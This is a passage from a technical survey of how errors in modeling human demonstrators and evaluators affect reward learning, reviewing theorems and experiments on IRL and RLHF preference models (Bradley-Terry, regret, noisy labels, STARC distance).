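Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose true reward is far from the estimate, even though the KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the model is arbitrarily small in every state and for every reward. They state that the squared error exceeds half the squared diameter of the parameter space, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards.

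In one example, the demonstrator picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. The highest reward comes from numbers near 0 when $\theta$ is near 0 and from numbers near 1 when $\theta$ is near 1. The learner assumes that the probability density of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward. From a single choice of 0.99, it infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But the demonstrator may really have a $\theta$ near 0 and be a billion times more likely to pick numbers extremely close to 0.99 than the model predicts. If the interval of favoured numbers is $10^{-15}$ wide, the demonstrator picks from it less than once in a million choices, and the divergence from the assumed model is only about 0.00001.

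The general proof puts an interval of width $\delta$ around each of the $n$ observed actions and raises the density there, but only for a demonstrator with reward $\theta^*$. The intervals have a total width of at most $n\delta$, so the divergence goes to zero with $\delta$. This works for any $\theta^*$, including one far from the estimate. The last step proves slightly less than the theorem states, because an estimate in the middle of the range is at most half the diameter from any true value. In that case, the proof guarantees a squared error of only a quarter of the squared diameter.

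Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen in practice, because the demonstrator's quirk has to match the exact actions the learner happened to see. In the example, a second choice would almost certainly fall outside the favoured interval and point to the true reward.

### A bound on the average error

Their positive result assumes that the model is strongly log-concave, which means that $\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$, as a function of $\theta$, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least $c>0$. Then

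$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side averages the divergence over the states that the demonstrator visits, and only at the true reward. A model can therefore be badly wrong about other states, or about people with other preferences, without increasing this average.

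With unlimited data the proof is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected negative log-likelihood under the assumed model. It is lowest at $\tilde\theta$ and curves upward at a rate of at least $c$, so

$$L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta)\ge\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

$L(\theta)$ also equals a constant plus the average divergence of the demonstrator's behaviour from the model's prediction at $\theta$. The left-hand side is therefore the divergence at $\theta^*$ minus the divergence at $\tilde\theta$. Since a divergence is never negative, the left-hand side is at most the divergence at $\theta^*$, and rearranging gives the bound.

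Hong and colleagues give a longer proof that requires both the assumed model and the real demonstrator to be log-concave, and it drops a term that isn't a true divergence and can have either sign. The shorter proof requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, which is more practical because engineers can check this for the model they chose but not for the people they are modelling.

Under log-concavity, an action cannot become less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again. This property is natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that lacks it. On a 3-by-3 grid, moving up is the best action when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

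They also apply the bound to two familiar human biases. Some demonstrators have false beliefs about the dynamics, meaning how actions lead to new states. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest total difference between the believed and true probabilities of the next state, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The divergence is then at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

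For a short-sighted demonstrator, who uses a discount rate $\gamma^*$ when the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

These limits are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, the first is $75{,}000\,\Delta_P$. They are useful because they show that the reward error goes to zero as the bias does, provided $c$ is positive.

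### Tests in gridworlds and Lunar Lander

In the first experiments, a simulated demonstrator crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. It can also stop at a waypoint worth 1, which may be nearer and safer. 30% of moves don't go as intended. The goal's true value is 3, which the learner has to infer, assuming that the demonstrator is noisily optimal.

Hong and colleagues made some demonstrators overconfident about their steering and others impatient. The overconfident ones headed for the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice, and the impatient ones settled for the waypoint. On all three grids, a small divergence from the assumed model produced a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

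The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The results were similar for simulated pilots who misjudged their sideways thrust and for pilots who hadn't finished training. These pilots had continuous actions, as in the negative theorem, but their biases weren't designed around the data.

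In the human test, 10 people played a version with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before travelling far enough sideways. The learner then used models that mixed a near-optimal policy with the imitated one in different proportions. As the share of the imitated policy rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sudden jumps.

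This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The series ends with the imitated policy, which is exactly right by construction, and all the earlier models are wrong in the same direction. More importantly, every experiment infers a single number, so none of them tests the case where errors in two parts of the reward cancel out in the observed behaviour.

### Strong preferences weaken the guarantee

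The bound applies to comparisons if we treat the question as the state and the answer as the action. With a single pair of options, the only unknown is the reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-likelihood curves downward at a rate of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of preferring the better option. The constant $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over the gaps that the learner considers possible. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a tie, 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, the guarantee is about 146 times weaker when the largest possible gap is 10 than when it is 5.

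Suppose an evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model but presses the wrong key once in every 100 comparisons. The results below assume unlimited answers from this evaluator.

| True gap | $p(1-p)$ | Fitted gap | Error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 2.82 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 4.08 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 4.59 | 5.41 | 44 |

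The slips never change the share of answers by more than one percentage point. This hardly matters at small gaps, where the bound is almost exact. At a gap of 10, the model predicts one dissenting answer in 22,000 comparisons, so slips outnumber genuine dissents by about 220 to 1 and the fitted gap is less than half the true one. The better option still gets the majority of answers in every row, so a method that used only the direction of the majority would be unaffected.

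A very unlikely answer acts like the tiny interval in the negative theorem, because multiplying its probability by a large factor barely changes the divergence. If the true gap is 28 and the evaluator makes a mistake once in a million comparisons, the divergence is about 0.000013, but the fitted gap is only about 14. Even with unlimited data and no adversary, a tiny modelling error can cause a large error in the reward unless something limits the size of the gaps.

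Comparing options that are closer in reward can reduce the error. Suppose two options differ in reward by 10, nine others are spaced evenly between them, and evaluators compare only neighbours. With the same 1% of slips, each step of 1 is estimated as 0.977, and the ten steps add up to 9.77. However, this works only if evaluators are less consistent when the options are closer. With the tired evaluator from earlier, who is right 95% of the time at any gap, each step would be estimated as 2.94 and the total as about 29.

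Errors in large reward gaps do the most harm when the model combines them to predict a comparison that nobody made. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies three options $i$, $j$ and $k$ where the data compare $i$ with $k$ and $k$ with $j$. Because odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of these two preferences determine the predicted probability $p_{ij}$ that people prefer $i$ to $j$.

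In their example, 99% of people prefer $i$ to $k$ and 98% prefer $j$ to $k$. Two models learn the second figure exactly, but one learns 99.99% for the first figure and the other learns 98.01%. Both are within one percentage point of the data. The first model predicts that 99.5% of people prefer $i$ to $j$, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

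The rate at which the prediction changes is

$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}}=\frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}.$$

The denominator is the same $p(1-p)$ that weakens the bound. For preferences of 99% and 98%, the rate is about 22, so an error of a tenth of a point in the learned preference moves the prediction by about two points. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that for any smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, some combinations of preferences push the rate above any limit, so changing the curve wouldn't solve this.

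How often this matters depends on the data. By their formula, the rate exceeds 2 for about 7% of all combinations of the two probabilities and exceeds 10 for about 0.3%. The sensitive combinations are those where $i$ and $j$ both beat $k$ easily or both lose to it easily. But they would make up most of a dataset that pairs good responses with obviously bad ones, and the reward would then be least reliable for choosing among good responses.

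Xu and Kankanhalli tested for the effect by training a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fitted the model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, and the rate at which the second beat the third varied in steps of 5 percentage points. No comparison paired the first with the third. The trained model's preference on that missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data, but some of the large swings fell outside the predicted region. The 5-point steps were also too coarse to check the prediction closely, because under the formula most of the swing, from 0 to 84%, happens within the first step.

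One suggestion is to weaken strong preferences in the data, which makes the model more robust but less faithful. Another is to ask people to rank three or more options at once. There is a proof that the sensitive region is smaller for rankings, but it compares probabilities of whole rankings with probabilities of pairs, so it doesn't directly show that rankings produce a better reward.

### What each model of a demonstrator tolerates

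*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines exactly which wrong assumptions are harmless. Let $f$ be the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour and $g$ the demonstrator's real rule. With unlimited data, the learner returns a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The mismatch between $f$ and $g$ is harmless if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$.

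They prove that if $f$ would identify the reward up to equivalence when correct, then $f$ tolerates $g$ exactly when $g=f\circ t$, where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. This means the demonstrator must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

Which modelling errors a particular model tolerates depends on which rewards count as equivalent. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how consistent the demonstrator is. If two rewards are equivalent when they have the same optimal policies, this model tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, such as one who acts optimally 90% of the time and at random otherwise.

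If equivalent rewards must rank all policies in the same order, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong $\beta$. The 90% demonstrator is now a problem, because random choices among inferior actions don't show which are slightly worse and which are disastrous. Maximum causal entropy, a related model in which the demonstrator trades reward against randomness, likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness. The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error under either definition of equivalence.

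These results can't distinguish a small error from a large one, so the 2024 paper replaces equivalence with a distance. The distance between the two lists of rewards would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are also close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate instead use a STARC metric, which removes the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies and rescales the rest to length 1. Half the distance between the two results is the STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimizing one reward loses little under the other, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, while a large one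 guarantees a large loss for some policies. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, the condition for tolerance has the same form as before, except that $t$ may now move each reward by a small STARC distance.

Skalse and Abate prove that some small changes in behaviour fail to meet this condition, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. A demonstrator who barely cares about the outcome acts almost at random, and so does one with opposite but equally weak preferences. In comparisons, a reward gap of 0.01 in favour of A predicts that 50.25% of people choose A, and the same gap in favour of B predicts 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the learned preference.

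A reward can be large and still have almost no influence on behaviour, so excluding small rewards doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem no longer applies if the part of the reward that influences behaviour has a fixed size. Small enough changes in the observed policy then have small effects on what the learner infers.

### A slightly wrong discount rate or environment

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the dynamics can leave the learned reward at a STARC distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards. The result holds for all three standard models and for essentially any environment where actions matter. It contradicts their 2023 supposition that a nearly correct discount rate or nearly correct dynamics would give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

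The cause is potential shaping, which changes the reward by adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving, adjusted for the discount. This doesn't affect the ranking of policies, so an observer can't detect it from behaviour, but the bonus cancels only at the discount rate used in the adjustment.

Suppose a demonstrator with a discount rate of 0.99 chooses an immediate reward of 0.5 over a two-step detour worth nothing. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.98 can explain this choice perfectly with a reward function that gives the detour −98 at the first step and 100 at the second, since $0.98\times100-98=0$. But at the demonstrator's own rate, the detour is worth $0.99\times100-98=1$ under the learned reward, which is more than 0.5, so the best policy is to take it. A smaller discount error can cause the same reversal if the rewards along the detour are larger.

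A wrong model of the dynamics causes a similar problem when the reward depends on where an action leads. On a slippery grid, for example, an attempt to move right might lead directly right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. Without slipping, the first reward is higher for going right and the second is higher for going left.

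These failures can occur even with a correct model. In their later article, Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner infers a reward using the correct discount rate and dynamics, and someone then uses that reward with slightly different ones, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards can be as large as 1. This happens because behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined, and changing either the discount rate or the dynamics makes that part matter.

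### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

| Premise | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Average over datasets and visited states, at the true reward | Every reward the demonstrator might have or the learner might return |
| Distance between rewards | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
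| Identifiability | Data single out one reward | Many rewards can fit equally well |

The difference in identifiability explains most of the apparent conflict. Potential shaping leaves every action probability unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Then $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite, so a learner that considers all possible rewards gets no guarantee. The example with payments of 98 and 100, however, can't arise in a gridworld where the only unknown is the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might remove some of their negative results, but the restricted set has to include the true reward, which is hard to ensure.

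The worst case may also be unlikely. A learner biased towards small rewards would never return rewards of 98 and 100 for a detour worth nothing. Skalse and Abate show how to make their analysis probabilistic. Suppose the true reward belongs to a restricted set with 95% probability, and the learner returns a member of that set whenever one fits the data. Then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95% probability. Nobody has yet shown that a realistic set of human preferences has such a guarantee.

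The two distance measures are large in opposite cases. Near a tie, the parameter error is small but the ranking can flip, whereas at a gap of 10 the ranking is safe but the fit may underestimate the gap by half. If engineers optimize the reward by itself, only the ranking matters, and mistakes about near-ties do little harm by the demonstrator's own standards even when the STARC distance is large. If they weigh the reward against something else, such as the usual penalty for changing a chatbot too much, the size of the reward matters too.

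Skalse and Abate's definition of tolerance is sometimes too strict for comparisons. It requires that some reward reproduce the real behaviour exactly, but usually no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the answers of an evaluator with a different preference curve from the Bradley-Terry one. Such an evaluator doesn't meet the definition even when all pairs come up equally often and the best-fitting reward ranks every option correctly.

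The theorems on the discount rate and the dynamics also apply less strongly to comparisons. Over a clip of $T$ steps, potential shaping changes the return by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, where $\Phi$ is the bonus for each state and $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states. Comparing clips that start or end in different states can therefore reveal the shaping, but it cancels if all clips have the same length and the same first and last states. Clips also show where each action led, so the two rewards on the slippery grid would give different returns. These advantages disappear if evaluators judge by regret, which depends on the discount rate and the dynamics. Most chatbot training scores a whole response in one step, so there is no discount rate or dynamics to get wrong, but near-ties and very strong preferences still cause the same problems.

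## Measured departures of people from the model and their cost

The bounds in the last section limit the reward error for a given modelling error, but only experiments with people can measure how far real people depart from the model. Simulations can show how much harm a known modelling error does, because the researchers choose the true reward themselves. A third group of studies corrupts the labels in language-model training data. These studies use more realistic data but seldom test a wrong preference model.

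### Summed reward or regret

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge clips by summed reward or by regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that anyone can still earn from state $s$. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big].$$

Regret is the amount of reward that the robot can no longer obtain because of its choices. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. A Bradley-Terry model based on summed reward predicts an even split in people's preferences, while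 one based on regret predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

Participants played the delivery game and learned its rewards, including $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the robot's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The regret model also predicted held-out answers better than the summed-reward model, with an average log loss of 0.57 against 0.62. A coin flip would score 0.69. The regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model gave it 54%. Neither model fits closely, but part of the loss is unavoidable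 because participants could answer "same", and no model can score below 0.69 on such an answer.

Fitting the wrong model did less harm than one might expect. With at least a tenth of the answers, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With smaller samples of 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. When the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps, they found no significant difference between the models.

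The summed-reward model looks far worse when it learns only from the first 1,437 answers. It scored −12.7 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, while the regret model scored 0.999 on the same data. The main cause was the ambiguity described earlier, where adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The researchers later added clips in which the trip ends early, and removing only those clips from the full dataset returned the score to −12.7. The regret model avoids this problem because adding a constant can change which actions are best, and therefore the regrets.

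### Why mistaking regret for reward often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the wrong model can do so well. If evaluators judge by regret and the learner fits summed reward, the learned reward for each step is the negative of that step's regret. Best actions therefore get 0 in every state, and all other actions get less. The highest possible total is then 0, and a policy reaches it only by always taking a best action, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward.

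This argument depends on the best action in every state having a learned reward of exactly 0, but the ambiguous constant can shift that reward. In the delivery example, a step towards the destination gets 0 and a step back gets −2. If the fit adds 0.5 to every step, going forward and back earns −1 in total, so the robot still does best by finishing its trip. If the fit adds 1.5, the same loop earns +1, and the robot does best by repeating it forever.

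Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared a policy that maximizes the total learned reward with one that takes the action with the highest learned value in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the most rewarding loop's reward predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue past the end of the trip, with a reward fixed at 0, moved the learned values of the best actions closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem entirely.

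In 100 simulated gridworlds, Knox and colleagues found that fitting a summed-reward model to regret-based answers worked better than fitting a regret model to answers based on summed reward. This seems to give an engineer who doesn't know how people judge some reason to keep the usual summed-reward model, even though it describes people less well than the regret model does.

For most chatbots, it makes no practical difference whether the score is a reward or a negative regret, because training looks for the single response with the highest score, which is the right procedure in either case. The distinction would matter if engineers added up the scores over a long conversation.

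### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's preferences fit the model. In one experiment they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. In another they taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose between clips. In a third they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

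The table shows how often the answers matched those of a greedy evaluator who uses the intended quantity. The first figure in each cell is for the control group.

| Intervention | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, answers in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
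| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Regret matched more answers than summed reward in all four control groups, which agrees with the 2022 experiment. It also left less room for improvement. Displaying the quantities had a large effect but requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows what is possible. Changing the question is the easiest intervention to use in practice, but it had a clear effect only for summed reward.

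Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a second game. Those participants found it harder to concentrate than those trained to use summed reward (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty), and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to draw attention to expected outcomes. Neither question significantly moved answers towards the model it was intended to promote, but the new one did move them towards regret.

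The display experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had 9 or 10. The significance tests treat every answer as independent, although one person's answers are likely to resemble each other, so the tests overstate the certainty of the smaller experiments' results.

A closer match to the model did not always produce a better reward. Participants trained to use summed reward followed the model much more closely than the control group, yet the rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal policies less often. The researchers again attribute this to the ambiguous constant. In the second game, regret training left the match unchanged but improved the learned rewards.

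The trained answers may also no longer express what people want. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, and the average rating was 4.2 out of 7 for summed reward and 6.3 for regret. Training people to use summed reward makes their answers more predictable partly by having them choose clips they don't consider better.

### Simulated evaluators with known faults

Early tests of reward learning for robots often used a simulated greedy evaluator. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with less perfect evaluators. One follows the Bradley-Terry model, and another is greedy but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, call close pairs equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip, so that the last step counts fully and the step ten before it counts 35% as much.

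Two learning algorithms used these answers to train simulated robots to walk and to handle objects. Both fitted a Bradley-Terry reward by maximum likelihood. They did fairly well with the greedy evaluator and with the ones who skipped pairs or declared ties, but often poorly with the Bradley-Terry evaluator and the one who made mistakes 10% of the time.

This result is surprising for anyone worried about misspecification, because the algorithms correctly model only the Bradley-Terry evaluator. The greedy evaluator violates the model badly but never gives a wrong answer. With a limited number of questions, noise in the answers evidently did more harm than the wrong preference curve. The evaluator who makes 10% mistakes has both a wrong curve and noisy answers, so that test can't separate their effects.

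### Demonstrators with the wrong kind of irrationality

A wrong model of a demonstrator can do much more harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who plan badly. Some were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over events. In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, the learner started with a prior probability for each reward and updated it by Bayes' rule after watching up to 30 actions. The paper scored the learner by log loss, which is high when the learner gives the true reward a low probability.

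When the learner knew exactly how the demonstrator planned, irrationality often helped it infer the reward. Every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did. An imperfect planner may act differently under rewards that would all lead a perfect planner to act the same way.

A driving simulation with four possible rewards shows the same effect. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead drove much the same way under all four, so even a learner with the right model gained only 0.004 of the 1.386 nats of information needed to identify the reward. A driver who planned 3 steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward gave enough weight to speed, so the learner gained 0.696 nats.

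When the learner wrongly assumed the usual Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who makes random mistakes but has no systematic bias, the resulting loss was much larger than the differences between the types of irrationality. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. The learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, and more such demonstrations would only make it more confident.

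The learner didn't need a perfect model. In many cases, assuming the right type of irrationality with the wrong strength was much better than assuming random mistakes. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount rate and a fixed planning horizon, was better than ignoring short-sightedness. A model of the right type is usually closer to the truth, so this fits the theoretical result that a small modelling error can have a small effect. But the researchers knew the right type in these simulations, and they would have to discover it for real people.

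### Options that the demonstrator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a bright package without noticing a cheaper and larger pack. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it infers that the shopper likes bright packaging and high prices. The problem mainly affects demonstrations, because in a comparison the learner knows which two options the evaluator saw.

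The experiment simulated demonstrators in four gridworlds with lava. It drew at random both the routes the demonstrator considered and the routes the learner assumed were available. The table shows how much return the learner's policy lost compared with a policy based on the right set of routes. Negative numbers mean the mistake increased the return.

| Routes the learner assumes | Did the demonstrator consider the best route? | Average loss |
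|---|---|---|
| Some of the demonstrator's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the demonstrator's and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the demonstrator's and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the demonstrator's and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the demonstrator's and others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the policy enough to cause a loss. The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses among 24 cases, the largest being 24.7. In these cases, the demonstrator overlooks the good routes and picks the best of the bad ones, while the learner doesn't account for the even worse routes that the demonstrator rejected. The chosen route is then the worst of those the learner considers, so the learner infers the opposite of the true preferences.

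The first two rows mirror each other because the demonstrator would choose the same route from either set. In such cases, swapping the set the learner assumes with the correct one reverses the sign of the learner's gain or loss but not its size. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average is zero. Freedman and colleagues prove this in general, but the gains and losses need not cancel if the learner's mistakes all go in one direction.

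They suggest assuming that people considered a large set of options, since this makes the disastrous case less likely, though still possible. In a fifth gridworld, the demonstrator considered only routes that end at the goal, but the learner assumed the demonstrator had also considered a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. That extra route led to a loss of 0.67.

### Noisy labels for language models

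Estimates of how many labels are wrong in preference data for chatbots vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human comparisons, at 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a trained model's predictions differed from 25% of the labels in the same dataset. Neither figure directly counts mistakes, because an evaluator who disagrees with a model or with other people may want something different.

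Most experiments add further noise by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does the same and presents the swaps as a stand-in for labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. Random swaps represent random mistakes well enough, but not people who consistently want different things.

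Some algebra shows why random swaps are a mild test. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is swapped, a preference probability $p$ becomes

$$p'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, every majority stays a majority. Every option's Borda count changes by the same formula, so the options keep their order. With unlimited data, unrestricted rewards and equal sampling of pairs, maximum likelihood therefore returns the same ranking, but with smaller gaps between rewards. Small gaps halve when $\varepsilon$ reaches 25%, and large gaps halve at a lower $\varepsilon$.

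*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping preference labels in HH-RLHF reduced the accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models much less than it reduced the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and a model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% swapped. The reward gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Someone who monitored only accuracy could miss the shrinking gap, which affects later training. The experiment adds random flips to real answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong preference model.

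The same is true of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on graded comparisons. When half of the labels were arbitrary, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Making half of the labels arbitrary is less severe than swapping them, since an arbitrary choice between two responses is right about half the time. When all of the labels were arbitrary, accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance. Preferences about safety were least affected by the noise, probably because they were clearer to begin with.

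Noise that depends on the responses is closer to a wrong preference model. If evaluators wrongly prefer longer responses, their mistakes don't cancel out and can reverse a majority. Suppose 80% of people would prefer a short answer to a long one on careful reading, but 60% of the labels for such pairs get swapped. The short answer then wins only 44% of the time, and more labels would make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

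*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested noise of this kind, making the chance of a swap depend on features such as length. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a related method called SimPO. The accuracy of both fell sharply as swaps became more common, while a version of DPO that estimates the chance of a swap for each pair did better. But raising the swap rate adds wrong labels as well as bias, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the bias alone. Measuring that would require keeping the number of wrong labels fixed and changing only which pairs they affect.

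*RLTHF* flipped labels that looked wrong because they conflicted with its model's predictions. These were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. It then trained chatbots with DPO on the original and the changed labels. Both versions beat the starting model, but the changed labels gave larger improvements, with win rates of 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% on TL;DR. This comparison measures the quality of the final chatbot and not just the accuracy of a reward model. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong preference model, because flipping the labels may have corrected real mistakes or may have removed genuine disagreements that no single reward could fit.

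## Feasible reward sets and the linear programs that compute them

A feasible reward set usually contains infinitely many rewards, but a linear program can find the maximum and minimum of any linear function of the reward over the set without listing them all.

### A cone of weights from comparisons

Suppose the reward of a chatbot's response is $w_1$ times its accuracy plus $w_2$ times its politeness. An evaluator prefers a response that is one unit more accurate but one unit less polite than the alternative, so $w_1\ge w_2$. The evaluator also prefers a response that is one unit less accurate but two units more polite than the alternative, so $2w_2\ge w_1$.

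Each answer restricts the weights to one side of a line through zero, as Shi and Knox (2026) describe in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. Together, the two answers leave a cone, here a wedge with its point at zero and edges through (1, 1) and (2, 1). Neither answer alone shows that accuracy is desirable, but adding twice the first inequality to the second gives $w_1\ge 0$. By Farkas's lemma, the answers determine the result of a new comparison exactly when its feature difference is a sum of non-negative multiples of the differences already judged.

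The evaluator's judgments don't settle every comparison. A response that is three units less accurate than its rival and four units more polite has a feature difference of (−3, 4). It scores 1 higher than its rival under weights of (1, 1) and 2 lower under (2, 1), and both sets of weights are consistent with everything the evaluator said. Under weights of zero, which also belong to the cone, the two responses tie.

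A Bradley-Terry fit would still predict a winner. With a small penalty on large weights, the fitted ratio of $w_1$ to $w_2$ is close to 3 to 2, which favors the more accurate response. As the penalty shrinks, the weights grow and the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers this response approaches 100%, even though the evaluator's two answers are equally consistent with the opposite preference.

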